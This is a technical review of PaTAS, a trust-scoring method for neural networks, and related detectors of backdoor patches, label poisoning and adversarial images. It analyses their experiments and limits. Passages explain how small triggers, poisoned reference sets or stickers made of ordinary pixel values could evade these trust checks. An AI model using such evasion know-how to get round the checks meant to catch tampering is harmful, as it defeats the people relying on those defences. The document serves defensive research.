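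For evidence that doesn't come as a simple count, Ouattara and colleagues propose two other rules in their work on whole datasets. One replaces the constant W with a weight for the uncertainty in the evidence. The other fixes the uncertainty in advance and divides the rest in proportion to the favourable and unfavourable evidence. With the uncertainty fixed at 0.1, eight favourable observations and two unfavourable ones give (0.72, 0.18, 0.1), and so do 800 and 200. This second rule suits cases where more of the same evidence would not reduce the uncertainty.

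They also break a broad claim about a dataset into narrower ones. For example, they treat "the dataset is not biased" as the claim that it is both accurate and representative, find evidence for each part, and multiply the two resulting opinions.

When there is no evidence, every feature gets (0, 0, 1). The output is then also completely uncertain, but the defender can still test the weights by passing a fully trusted input through the trust nodes. Ouattara and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the opinions themselves. They make no security claims about attacks that only change the input at run time, such as an adversarial patch on a clean model, though unusual pixel values might still reveal the patch.

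### Uncertainty at the output

An older use of subjective logic puts opinions only on a network's predictions. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, train a classifier to output an amount of evidence for each label instead of a probability. If there are K labels and e₁, e₂ and so on are the amounts of evidence, then

S = e₁ + e₂ + … + K

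trust in label k = e_k/S

uncertainty = K/S

If a digit classifier with ten labels has 40 units of evidence for one digit and none for the others, S is 50. Trust in that digit is then 0.8, and uncertainty is 0.2. K has the same role here as W in PaTAS.

The loss function rewards evidence for the correct label and penalises prediction errors and variance. A further penalty pushes evidence for wrong labels towards zero, so that the network learns to output high uncertainty when it can't classify an image. Sensoy and colleagues demonstrated this by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. At some angles a standard network classified it as a 2 or a 5 with high confidence, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose once the digit had turned by about 50 degrees.

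Ouattara and colleagues object that this method assumes clean training data and doesn't assess individual inputs. The objection is sound for backdoors. A network trained on poisoned images should learn to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label, so a patched image could receive a wrong label with very little uncertainty. Ouattara and colleagues make the same objection to their earlier method from *Quantifying calibration error in modern neural networks through evidence based theory* (2024), which groups a model's output probabilities into clusters and turns them into opinions.

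Even on clean data, the uncertainty from evidential deep learning is hard to interpret. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that it is relative, so it may show that one input is more uncertain than another without giving a meaningful level for either. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites proofs that minimising an evidential loss drives the predicted distribution towards a single point, which leaves no uncertainty. In practice, stopping training early and penalising overconfidence can prevent this, so the method can still be a useful rule of thumb.

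### DeepTrust

The closest forerunner of PaTAS is DeepTrust, which *There Is Hope After All* (Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan, 2020) introduced to score trust in a whole network. Like PaTAS, it carries opinions from the data through the layers. It gives each training example a single opinion, because someone who finds a damaged example may be unable to tell which feature or label is at fault. This makes it unsuitable for an image with a patch in one corner and clean pixels everywhere else.

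DeepTrust multiplies the opinions on a weight and an input where the network multiplies their values, and uses averaging fusion where the network adds. At the output layer, it also counts how often the network's answers come close to the true labels, forms an opinion from these counts, and fuses it with the opinion from the earlier layers.

Ouattara and colleagues argue that this mixes incompatible operations, because fusion is meant for different sources' opinions about the same statement, while multiplication combines opinions about different statements. PaTAS treats each weighted input as a separate source's opinion about the neuron's output, so that fusion applies. If a weight is fully distrusted and its input is fully trusted, multiplication gives complete distrust, while discounting gives complete uncertainty. PaTAS still multiplies opinions in step 5 of its update, but there it does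 so to require several conditions at once.

Their other objection, that DeepTrust is specified only for a single layer, is mistaken. Cheng and colleagues set out the calculation for networks with several hidden layers and tested networks with up to five.

The DeepTrust experiments give a better reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues randomly changed the labels of part of MNIST and marked the damaged examples as completely uncertain. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the trust score fell from 78% with no damage to 50% with 20% damage. It then stayed at 50% up to 100% damage, while accuracy fell from 72% to 36%. For a network with two layers of 500 neurons, the score levelled off at 25%, although the two networks were about equally accurate. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the first network is more robust, but such round, constant scores may be due more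 to the formulas than to the networks.

They also applied DeepTrust to a network that used opinion polls to predict the 2016 US presidential election. The network predicted that Clinton would win, and DeepTrust gave that prediction a trust score of only 0.21. But they calculated the score using the actual election results as fully trusted data, so it doesn't show that DeepTrust could have warned anyone before the election.

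### Gradients as evidence

The most questionable step in PaTAS is inferring trust from gradients. Large gradients are normal early in training and can also result from a high learning rate or an unusual batch. Ouattara and colleagues reply that label trust determines how much the gradient evidence counts, and that PaTAS compares gradients with a threshold ε, which the developer should set according to the usual gradient size in the task. They accept that gradient size is only a proxy. They claim that the scores are informative for whole classes and paths, but not that the opinion about a single weight measures that weight's reliability.

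Small gradients can also be misleading. A weight's gradient is the neuron's error signal multiplied by the input, so if black pixels have the value 0, the weights attached to MNIST's black corners have zero gradient on every clean digit. PaTAS counts this as favourable evidence, although in Manoj and Blum's analysis these are the free weights that let an attacker plant a corner patch.

A successful backdoor has a similar effect. Once the network has learned the trigger, it predicts the poisoned examples' false labels with little error, so those examples produce small gradients. Random label errors are harder to fit and should keep producing large ones. Large gradients may therefore be a better sign of random label errors than of a backdoor. To detect a backdoor, PaTAS would have to rely on low-trust opinions about the labels or the patch pixels.

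### Trust without influence

PaTAS also ignores how strongly each feature affects the output. Ouattara and colleagues illustrate their method with a formula that estimates the rent of a flat as 10 times its size plus 100 times its number of rooms. If the size is distrusted, the number of rooms is trusted and both weights have the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2), averaging fusion gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The result would be the same if each room added 0.1 to the rent instead of 100, even though the estimate would then depend almost entirely on the distrusted size.

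This matters a great deal for small patches. Suppose that 16 of an image's 784 pixels are distrusted and every weight has a projected probability of 0.9. The opinion on a neuron that receives all the pixels is then (0.88, 0.02, 0.1), even if the patch alone determines the label. If opinions were weighted by each pixel's share of the neuron's input, and the patch supplied 90% of that input, distrust would be 0.81 instead of 0.02.

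Ouattara and colleagues reply that they left influence out on purpose, because trust should reflect where a quantity came from and how reliable it is. That is reasonable for someone auditing data sources, but someone deciding whether to act on a prediction needs to know whether the untrustworthy pixels changed it, and they can't learn that from a distrust of 0.02. Selecting or weighting neurons by their activity adds some information about influence, but it doesn't measure how much each pixel contributed.

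Weighting opinions by influence would not be straightforward either. Some inputs raise a neuron's total and others lower it, so their shares of the total can be negative or exceed 100%. Ouattara and colleagues leave to future work a rule that fully accounts for the size of weights and activations.

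## Experiments on trust scores for patched and poisoned inputs

In tests with a planted patch, PaTAS assigned much less trust to a digit with partly false training labels than to one with correct labels. The patch itself hardly changed the trust scores, even when the experimenters marked its pixels as distrusted. All the published results come from the team that designed PaTAS, and nobody else seems to have repeated the experiments.

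### A patch that swaps 6 and 9

Ouattara and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on a poisoned version of MNIST. They pasted a patch in the top left corner of some 6s and 9s, then labelled the patched 6s as 9s and the patched 9s as 6s. They gave PaTAS full knowledge of the attack by marking the patch pixels and the false labels as distrusted and everything else as trusted.

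They describe one third of the training images as poisoned, but 6s and 9s make up only about a fifth of MNIST. They probably altered a third of the 6s and 9s, or about 6.6% of all the images. If they had also patched other digits and kept the correct labels, the network should have learned to classify those digits despite the patch, but it did not.

The table shows results for patches of four sizes. The trust values describe the whole network, given a fully trusted input.

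| Patch | Share of image | Trust in label 3 | Trust in label 6 | Accuracy on clean 6s | Accuracy on patched 6s | Accuracy on patched 3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 0.1% | 0.897 | 0.577 | 97.3% | 0.8% | 78.2% |
| 4 by 4 | 2.0% | 0.895 | 0.576 | 97.4% | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| 10 by 10 | 12.8% | 0.881 | 0.570 | 97.4% | 0.8% | 22.1% |
| 27 by 27 | 93.0% | 0.697 | 0.490 | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |

A single pixel was enough to make the network misclassify about 99% of patched 6s. Accuracy on clean digits did not reveal this, but trust in label 6 was about 0.3 lower than trust in label 3 for all but the largest patch.

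The patch also caused the network to misclassify 3s, which were not part of the attack. The network had probably seen the patch only on images labelled 6 or 9, so it may have learned to treat the patch as evidence for those two labels. Larger patches caused it to misclassify more 3s. The 27 by 27 patch is a special case because it hides nearly the whole digit, so no classifier could do well on what remains.

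The scores for single predictions showed a similar gap. With the 4 by 4 patch, clean 3s had a trust of 0.884 and clean 6s had 0.503. The low score is a reasonable warning about how the network learned to recognise 6s, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular answer. A cut-off between the two values would reject the clean 6s as a class, although the network classified 97.6% of them correctly.

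### Sixteen pixels out of 784

Ouattara and colleagues compared the trust score for patched 6s with and without distrust in the patch. Marking the 16 patch pixels as distrusted lowered the score from 0.503 to 0.493. Without that marking, a patched 6 had the same score as a clean 6, even though the network got almost every patched 6 wrong.

The size of the drop follows from averaging. If all 784 pixels count equally and 16 of them lose their trust, the score should fall to

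0.503 × 768/784 = 0.493

which is exactly the reported value. The missing 0.010 becomes distrust. By the same calculation, distrusting a one-pixel trigger would lower the score by about 0.0006, although one pixel misled the network just as often as sixteen did. To halve the score, a defender would have to distrust half of the image.

The experiment confirms the objection that PaTAS ignores influence. Averaging works well enough for randomly scattered faults, but an attacker trains the network to rely on one particular 2% of the image. The gap between clean 3s and clean 6s was 0.381, about 38 times the effect of distrusting the patch, so nearly all of the useful signal came from training rather than from the pixels of the image being classified.

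An earlier version of Ouattara and colleagues' work reports a different pattern. With another network, distrusting a 4 by 4 patch lowered trust from 0.449 to 0.350 and raised distrust from 0 to 0.100. Averaging would give this result if the patch made up 16 of about 72 inputs. Most of a digit image is black, so this could happen if the calculation skipped inactive pixels, but this is a guess. Clean 3s and clean 6s had almost the same trust in that version (0.484 and 0.482). Whether PaTAS responds mainly to false labels or to the patch therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and the details of the calculation.

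### How far the scores follow the supplied opinions

In the patch experiment, PaTAS received information about which labels were false, so it is hard to judge how much it inferred from the network's behaviour. A simpler test on medical data helps to separate these two sources of information.

Ouattara and colleagues trained a small network to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant, using 569 records with 30 measurements each. They added noise to the features or labels that they marked as uncertain, and replaced the ones that they marked as distrusted. When they replaced every label with the opposite one, the network fitted the false labels with 96% to 98% accuracy in training but scored only 3% to 4% on correctly labelled test records. Trust fell to zero, as it should. The less extreme cases were harder to interpret:

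| Features | Labels | Trust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 85% |
| Same noisy data, opinion (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | Same noisy data, opinion (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.11 | 85% |

The paper reports a strong correlation between trust and test accuracy, and ranking by either gives broadly the same order. But trust fell from 0.88 to 0.32 when accuracy dropped by one percentage point, and by only another 0.04 when accuracy dropped by a further eleven points.

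The last two rows use the same degraded data and have the same accuracy, but their opinions differ. Both opinions have a projected probability of 0.5. The mixed one contains more trust, yet its score is less than half the other's because distrust builds up during training. Someone who is unsure how to describe a doubtful dataset could therefore get very different scores for the same network. These figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

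Results on MNIST were similar. With noisy data marked as fully uncertain, enlarging the hidden layer from 16 to 128 neurons raised test accuracy from 72% to 93% but raised trust only from 0.306 to 0.337. A network with 16 hidden neurons trained on clean data marked as trusted had a trust of 0.778 and an accuracy of 95%.

PaTAS is supposed to add its own evidence from the training gradients. But on clean MNIST data, raising the gradient threshold ε from 0.05 to 1 left trust unchanged at 0.989. Nearly all the gradients must already have been below 0.05, so PaTAS was counting almost everything as favourable. With noisy data and 128 hidden neurons, doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.1 left trust at 0.337. The patch experiment used a network of the same size and an ε of 0.05, so the gap it found between 3s and 6s probably came more from the supplied opinions than from the gradients.

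A very low threshold ε can reduce trust scores. At 0.001, trust in the network trained on clean data fell to 0.573, and on the tumour records, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the best score from 0.88 to 0.62. A developer has to choose ε before the scores can be interpreted, and a poor choice can produce low scores that look like the result of bad data.

Ouattara and colleagues also tested whether PaTAS could reveal wrong labels without any test images. They flipped different shares of the training labels, and at every rate they tested, trust was 31.7% lower than for a network trained on correct labels. They call this a tripwire because it shows that something is wrong but not how much. The network's average confidence tracked the severity of the damage better, but measuring it required clean images that the network had not trained on.

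A trust score that could detect wrong labels without a clean test set would be valuable, particularly if it responded to only a few of them. It is puzzling, though, that the score drops by the same amount however many labels are wrong. If the evidence came from gradients, more wrong labels should cause more large corrections and a bigger drop. A fixed drop would make more sense if it came from the opinions about the labels, but then the developer would already have to suspect the labels. The DeepTrust scores of Cheng and colleagues also levelled off once part of the data was damaged. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, label noise lowered PaTAS's trust from 0.697 to 0.521, a fall of 25%.

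### Estimating trust from the pixels

When the trigger is unknown, Ouattara and colleagues estimate trust in each pixel from its usual values in a reference set of clean images. Let μ be the pixel's average in that set and σ its standard deviation. If σ is less than 2% of the full range from dark to light, the method raises it to that level. For a new image with value x at that pixel,

z = |x − μ|/σ

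conformity g = exp(−(z − 1)²/2) if z is above 1, and 1 otherwise

weight w = (median σ/σ)², up to a maximum of 64

A value within one standard deviation of the average conforms fully. Beyond that, conformity falls quickly, to 0.61 at two standard deviations and 0.14 at three. The weight is larger for pixels that hardly vary, on the reasoning that an unusual value there is harder to explain as ordinary variation.

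Each pixel then contributes 50wg units of favourable evidence and 50w(1 − g) units of unfavourable evidence. The method adds these up over the image and applies the usual evidence rule. On MNIST the total is roughly 640,000 units, so uncertainty almost disappears and the result is the weighted share of the image that looks normal.

This is well suited to a patch in the corner of an MNIST digit. A pixel that is black in every clean image has the minimum σ, so turning it white moves it 50 standard deviations from its average and its conformity drops to zero. The largest weight on MNIST was 52.3, so a whitened pixel with that weight supplies about 2,600 units of unfavourable evidence, compared with 50 units of favourable evidence from a typical pixel with a normal value. The most heavily weighted tenth of the pixels hold 32% of the total weight. If the patch lies among them, its 16 pixels account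 for about 6.5% of the score, up from 2% under equal weighting.

With a clean reference set, a change of that size was enough for the estimated trust to separate patched digits from unpatched ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000). When the reference set was poisoned, the AUROC was only 0.73 and 0.67.

The formula explains most of this loss. Suppose 5% of the reference images have a white patch in the corner. The standard deviation of each patch pixel rises from the 2% minimum to about 22% of the full range, which cuts the pixel's weight from 52 to about 0.4. Its white value is still unusual, but the pixel now counts for less than an ordinary one. Poisoning therefore disables the check unless the defender has a separate source of clean images. Those images may be more useful for the screening methods that need a few trusted examples per class.

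The position of the patch matters too. If a pixel near the middle of the image is white in half of the reference digits and black in the other half, its average is mid-grey and its standard deviation is half the full range. Black and white then both lie exactly one standard deviation from the average, so both conform fully. A white patch there would raise no suspicion, however strongly the network responded to it.

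These estimates replaced the experimenters' knowledge only at run time. Ouattara and colleagues report no experiment in which they trained PaTAS on the poisoned digits with estimated opinions about the labels. The low trust in 6s still depended on someone marking the false labels, and a real victim of poisoning would have to find those labels first. Votes from several labellers might show which labels are false, but nobody has tested voting together with PaTAS on patched data.

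### Comparison with other detectors

The wider comparison with other methods did not involve patches. Ouattara and colleagues tested whether each method could pick out images with random values in randomly chosen pixels, and images of the wrong kind altogether, such as clothes shown to a digit classifier. For this they combined three quantities into one score,

score = Pc + (1 − P)/K

where c is the network's confidence in its answer, K is the number of labels and P is the trust in the pixels multiplied by the trust in the active part of the network. With ten labels, a confidence of 0.98 and a P of 0.6, the score is 0.63. If P is zero, the score falls to 0.1, the same as a random guess.

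The simplest competing method uses confidence alone. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network 30 times, each time with a random 20% of its neurons switched off, and measures how much the answers vary. The comparison also included evidential deep learning, from Sensoy and colleagues. The table shows AUROCs for convolutional networks trained on digits, clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10).

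| Method | Damaged digits | Clothes shown to digit network | Damaged clothes | Digits shown to clothes network | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaTAS, combined score | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.859 | 0.201 | 0.732 |
| Pixel conformity alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.481 | 0.723 |
| Confidence | 0.662 | 0.967 | 0.711 | 0.281 | 0.700 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.605 | 0.978 | 0.616 | 0.712 | 0.622 |
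| Evidential deep learning | 0.527 | 0.820 | 0.522 | 0.608 | 0.525 |

PaTAS beat the methods that look only at the network's output in four of the five tests. But comparing pixels with their usual values, without a trust network, did even better in three of those four and slightly worse in the other. PaTAS's advantage over confidence and dropout therefore came mainly from examining the input, and carrying the opinions through the network usually made detection worse.

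In the remaining test, PaTAS did much worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.201. A digit shown to the clothes network got a higher trust score than an item of clothing about 80% of the time. Digits are mostly black and activate few of the network's filters, and PaTAS gives higher scores to such short paths. Ouattara and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using the score to detect unfamiliar images in such cases.

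The experiments on fully connected networks also included two detectors that examine learned features. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for a class, allowing for the usual spread in each direction. The other measures the distance to the nearest training examples. These detectors are a fairer comparison than confidence, since PaTAS also uses information about what normal data look like. The tests on convolutional networks, which are closer to those used in practice, did not include them.

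Finding damaged images is also different from finding wrong answers, because a network can often classify a damaged digit correctly. For deciding which answers to accept, PaTAS was no better than plain confidence in two tests that measured how well each score ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On undamaged digits, both had an AUROC of 0.986, while evidential deep learning reached 0.996. On a mixture of clean and damaged photographs, where the damage did cause mistakes, confidence did slightly better than PaTAS (0.807 against 0.798).

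Random damage is a poor substitute for a patch because it affects many pixels and tends to make a network less certain, whereas a trigger changes a few pixels and makes the network confident in the attacker's label. *PSBD* (2024) found that ordinary dropout uncertainty was not enough to separate clean training images from backdoored ones. Its screening method, which Yang and colleagues later tested, instead checks whether the predicted label changes when dropout is turned on. In a poisoned network, backdoored images tend to keep their predicted labels, while those of clean images change more readily. Dropout could therefore be more useful against triggers than its results on random damage suggest, if the defender measures label changes rather than uncertainty.

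Adversarial patches also cause trouble for methods based on confidence. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted ten existing patches onto all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, in three sizes and at every second pixel position, and recorded the network's errors and confidence. Patches covering as little as 2% of the image caused confident mistakes. The same collection could be used to test whether a trust score distinguishes patches that change the network's answer from patches that don't, which nobody has yet tried. An average over pixels would treat equally sized patches over the main object and the background alike, even if only one of them changed the answer.

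### Images without fixed black corners

PaTAS could barely detect damage on German traffic signs, where its AUROC was 0.545. Ouattara and colleagues had included this dataset to find where the method stops working, and their pixel weights indicated that it would fail before they trained a network. On MNIST, 40% of the pixels had a weight of at least 4, whereas the largest weight on the traffic signs was 1.8. Background, lighting and sign colour vary so much that no pixel has a value an attacker must avoid.

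Suppose a pixel in the traffic-sign images has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 60, on a scale from 0 to 255. Any value from 40 to 160 then conforms fully. An attacker could make a sticker entirely from such values, and it would get perfect pixel trust. In the corner of an MNIST image, the attacker could raise a black pixel by only about 5 units before its conformity began to fall.

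An older detector had the same dependence on MNIST. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting images with small changes designed to mislead a classifier, and found ways to evade all of them. One method looked for activity in the directions along which ordinary images vary least. It worked on MNIST because those directions correspond mostly to the border pixels, which the attacks had made slightly lighter. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and altered images. They also noted that even on MNIST, an attacker might evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged.

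Small, aligned images are still useful for checking the calculation. Because the experimenters know which pixels and labels they changed, they can see whether distrust reaches the output and by how much, which is how they found the weak effect of the patch. A perfect score on such images shows that a bright square in an always-black corner is easy to notice, but it gives little reason to expect the same for a sticker photographed from a moving car. There, the sticker falls on different pixels in every image, and a given pixel may show sky in one image and a sign in the next. The largest networks in these experiments were also far smaller than those in current vehicles or robots, and none of the tests included an attacker trying to keep the trust score high.

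If an image has no pixels with predictable values, the evidence against a patch has to come from somewhere else. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses a robot's own sense of position. A robot arm measures the angles of its joints, so software can compare where the arm should be with what the camera shows. The method summarises the mismatch in a number D. When D indicates an attack, the method scores each pixel by

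pixel score = |average of ∂D/∂pixel over several noisy copies of the image|

which measures how strongly that pixel affects the mismatch. The arm itself also gets high scores, so the method uses the joint angles to work out where the arm should appear and leaves out that area. It then ranks the remaining parts of the image and makes the robot's model ignore the most suspicious ones.

A small patch can get a high score here, because the method does not average it with hundreds of harmless pixels. The joint sensors also provide information that a sticker cannot alter. But the method can locate only patches that disturb the comparison between camera and joints, and an attacker who knew about the method could look for a patch that misleads the robot without disturbing that comparison.
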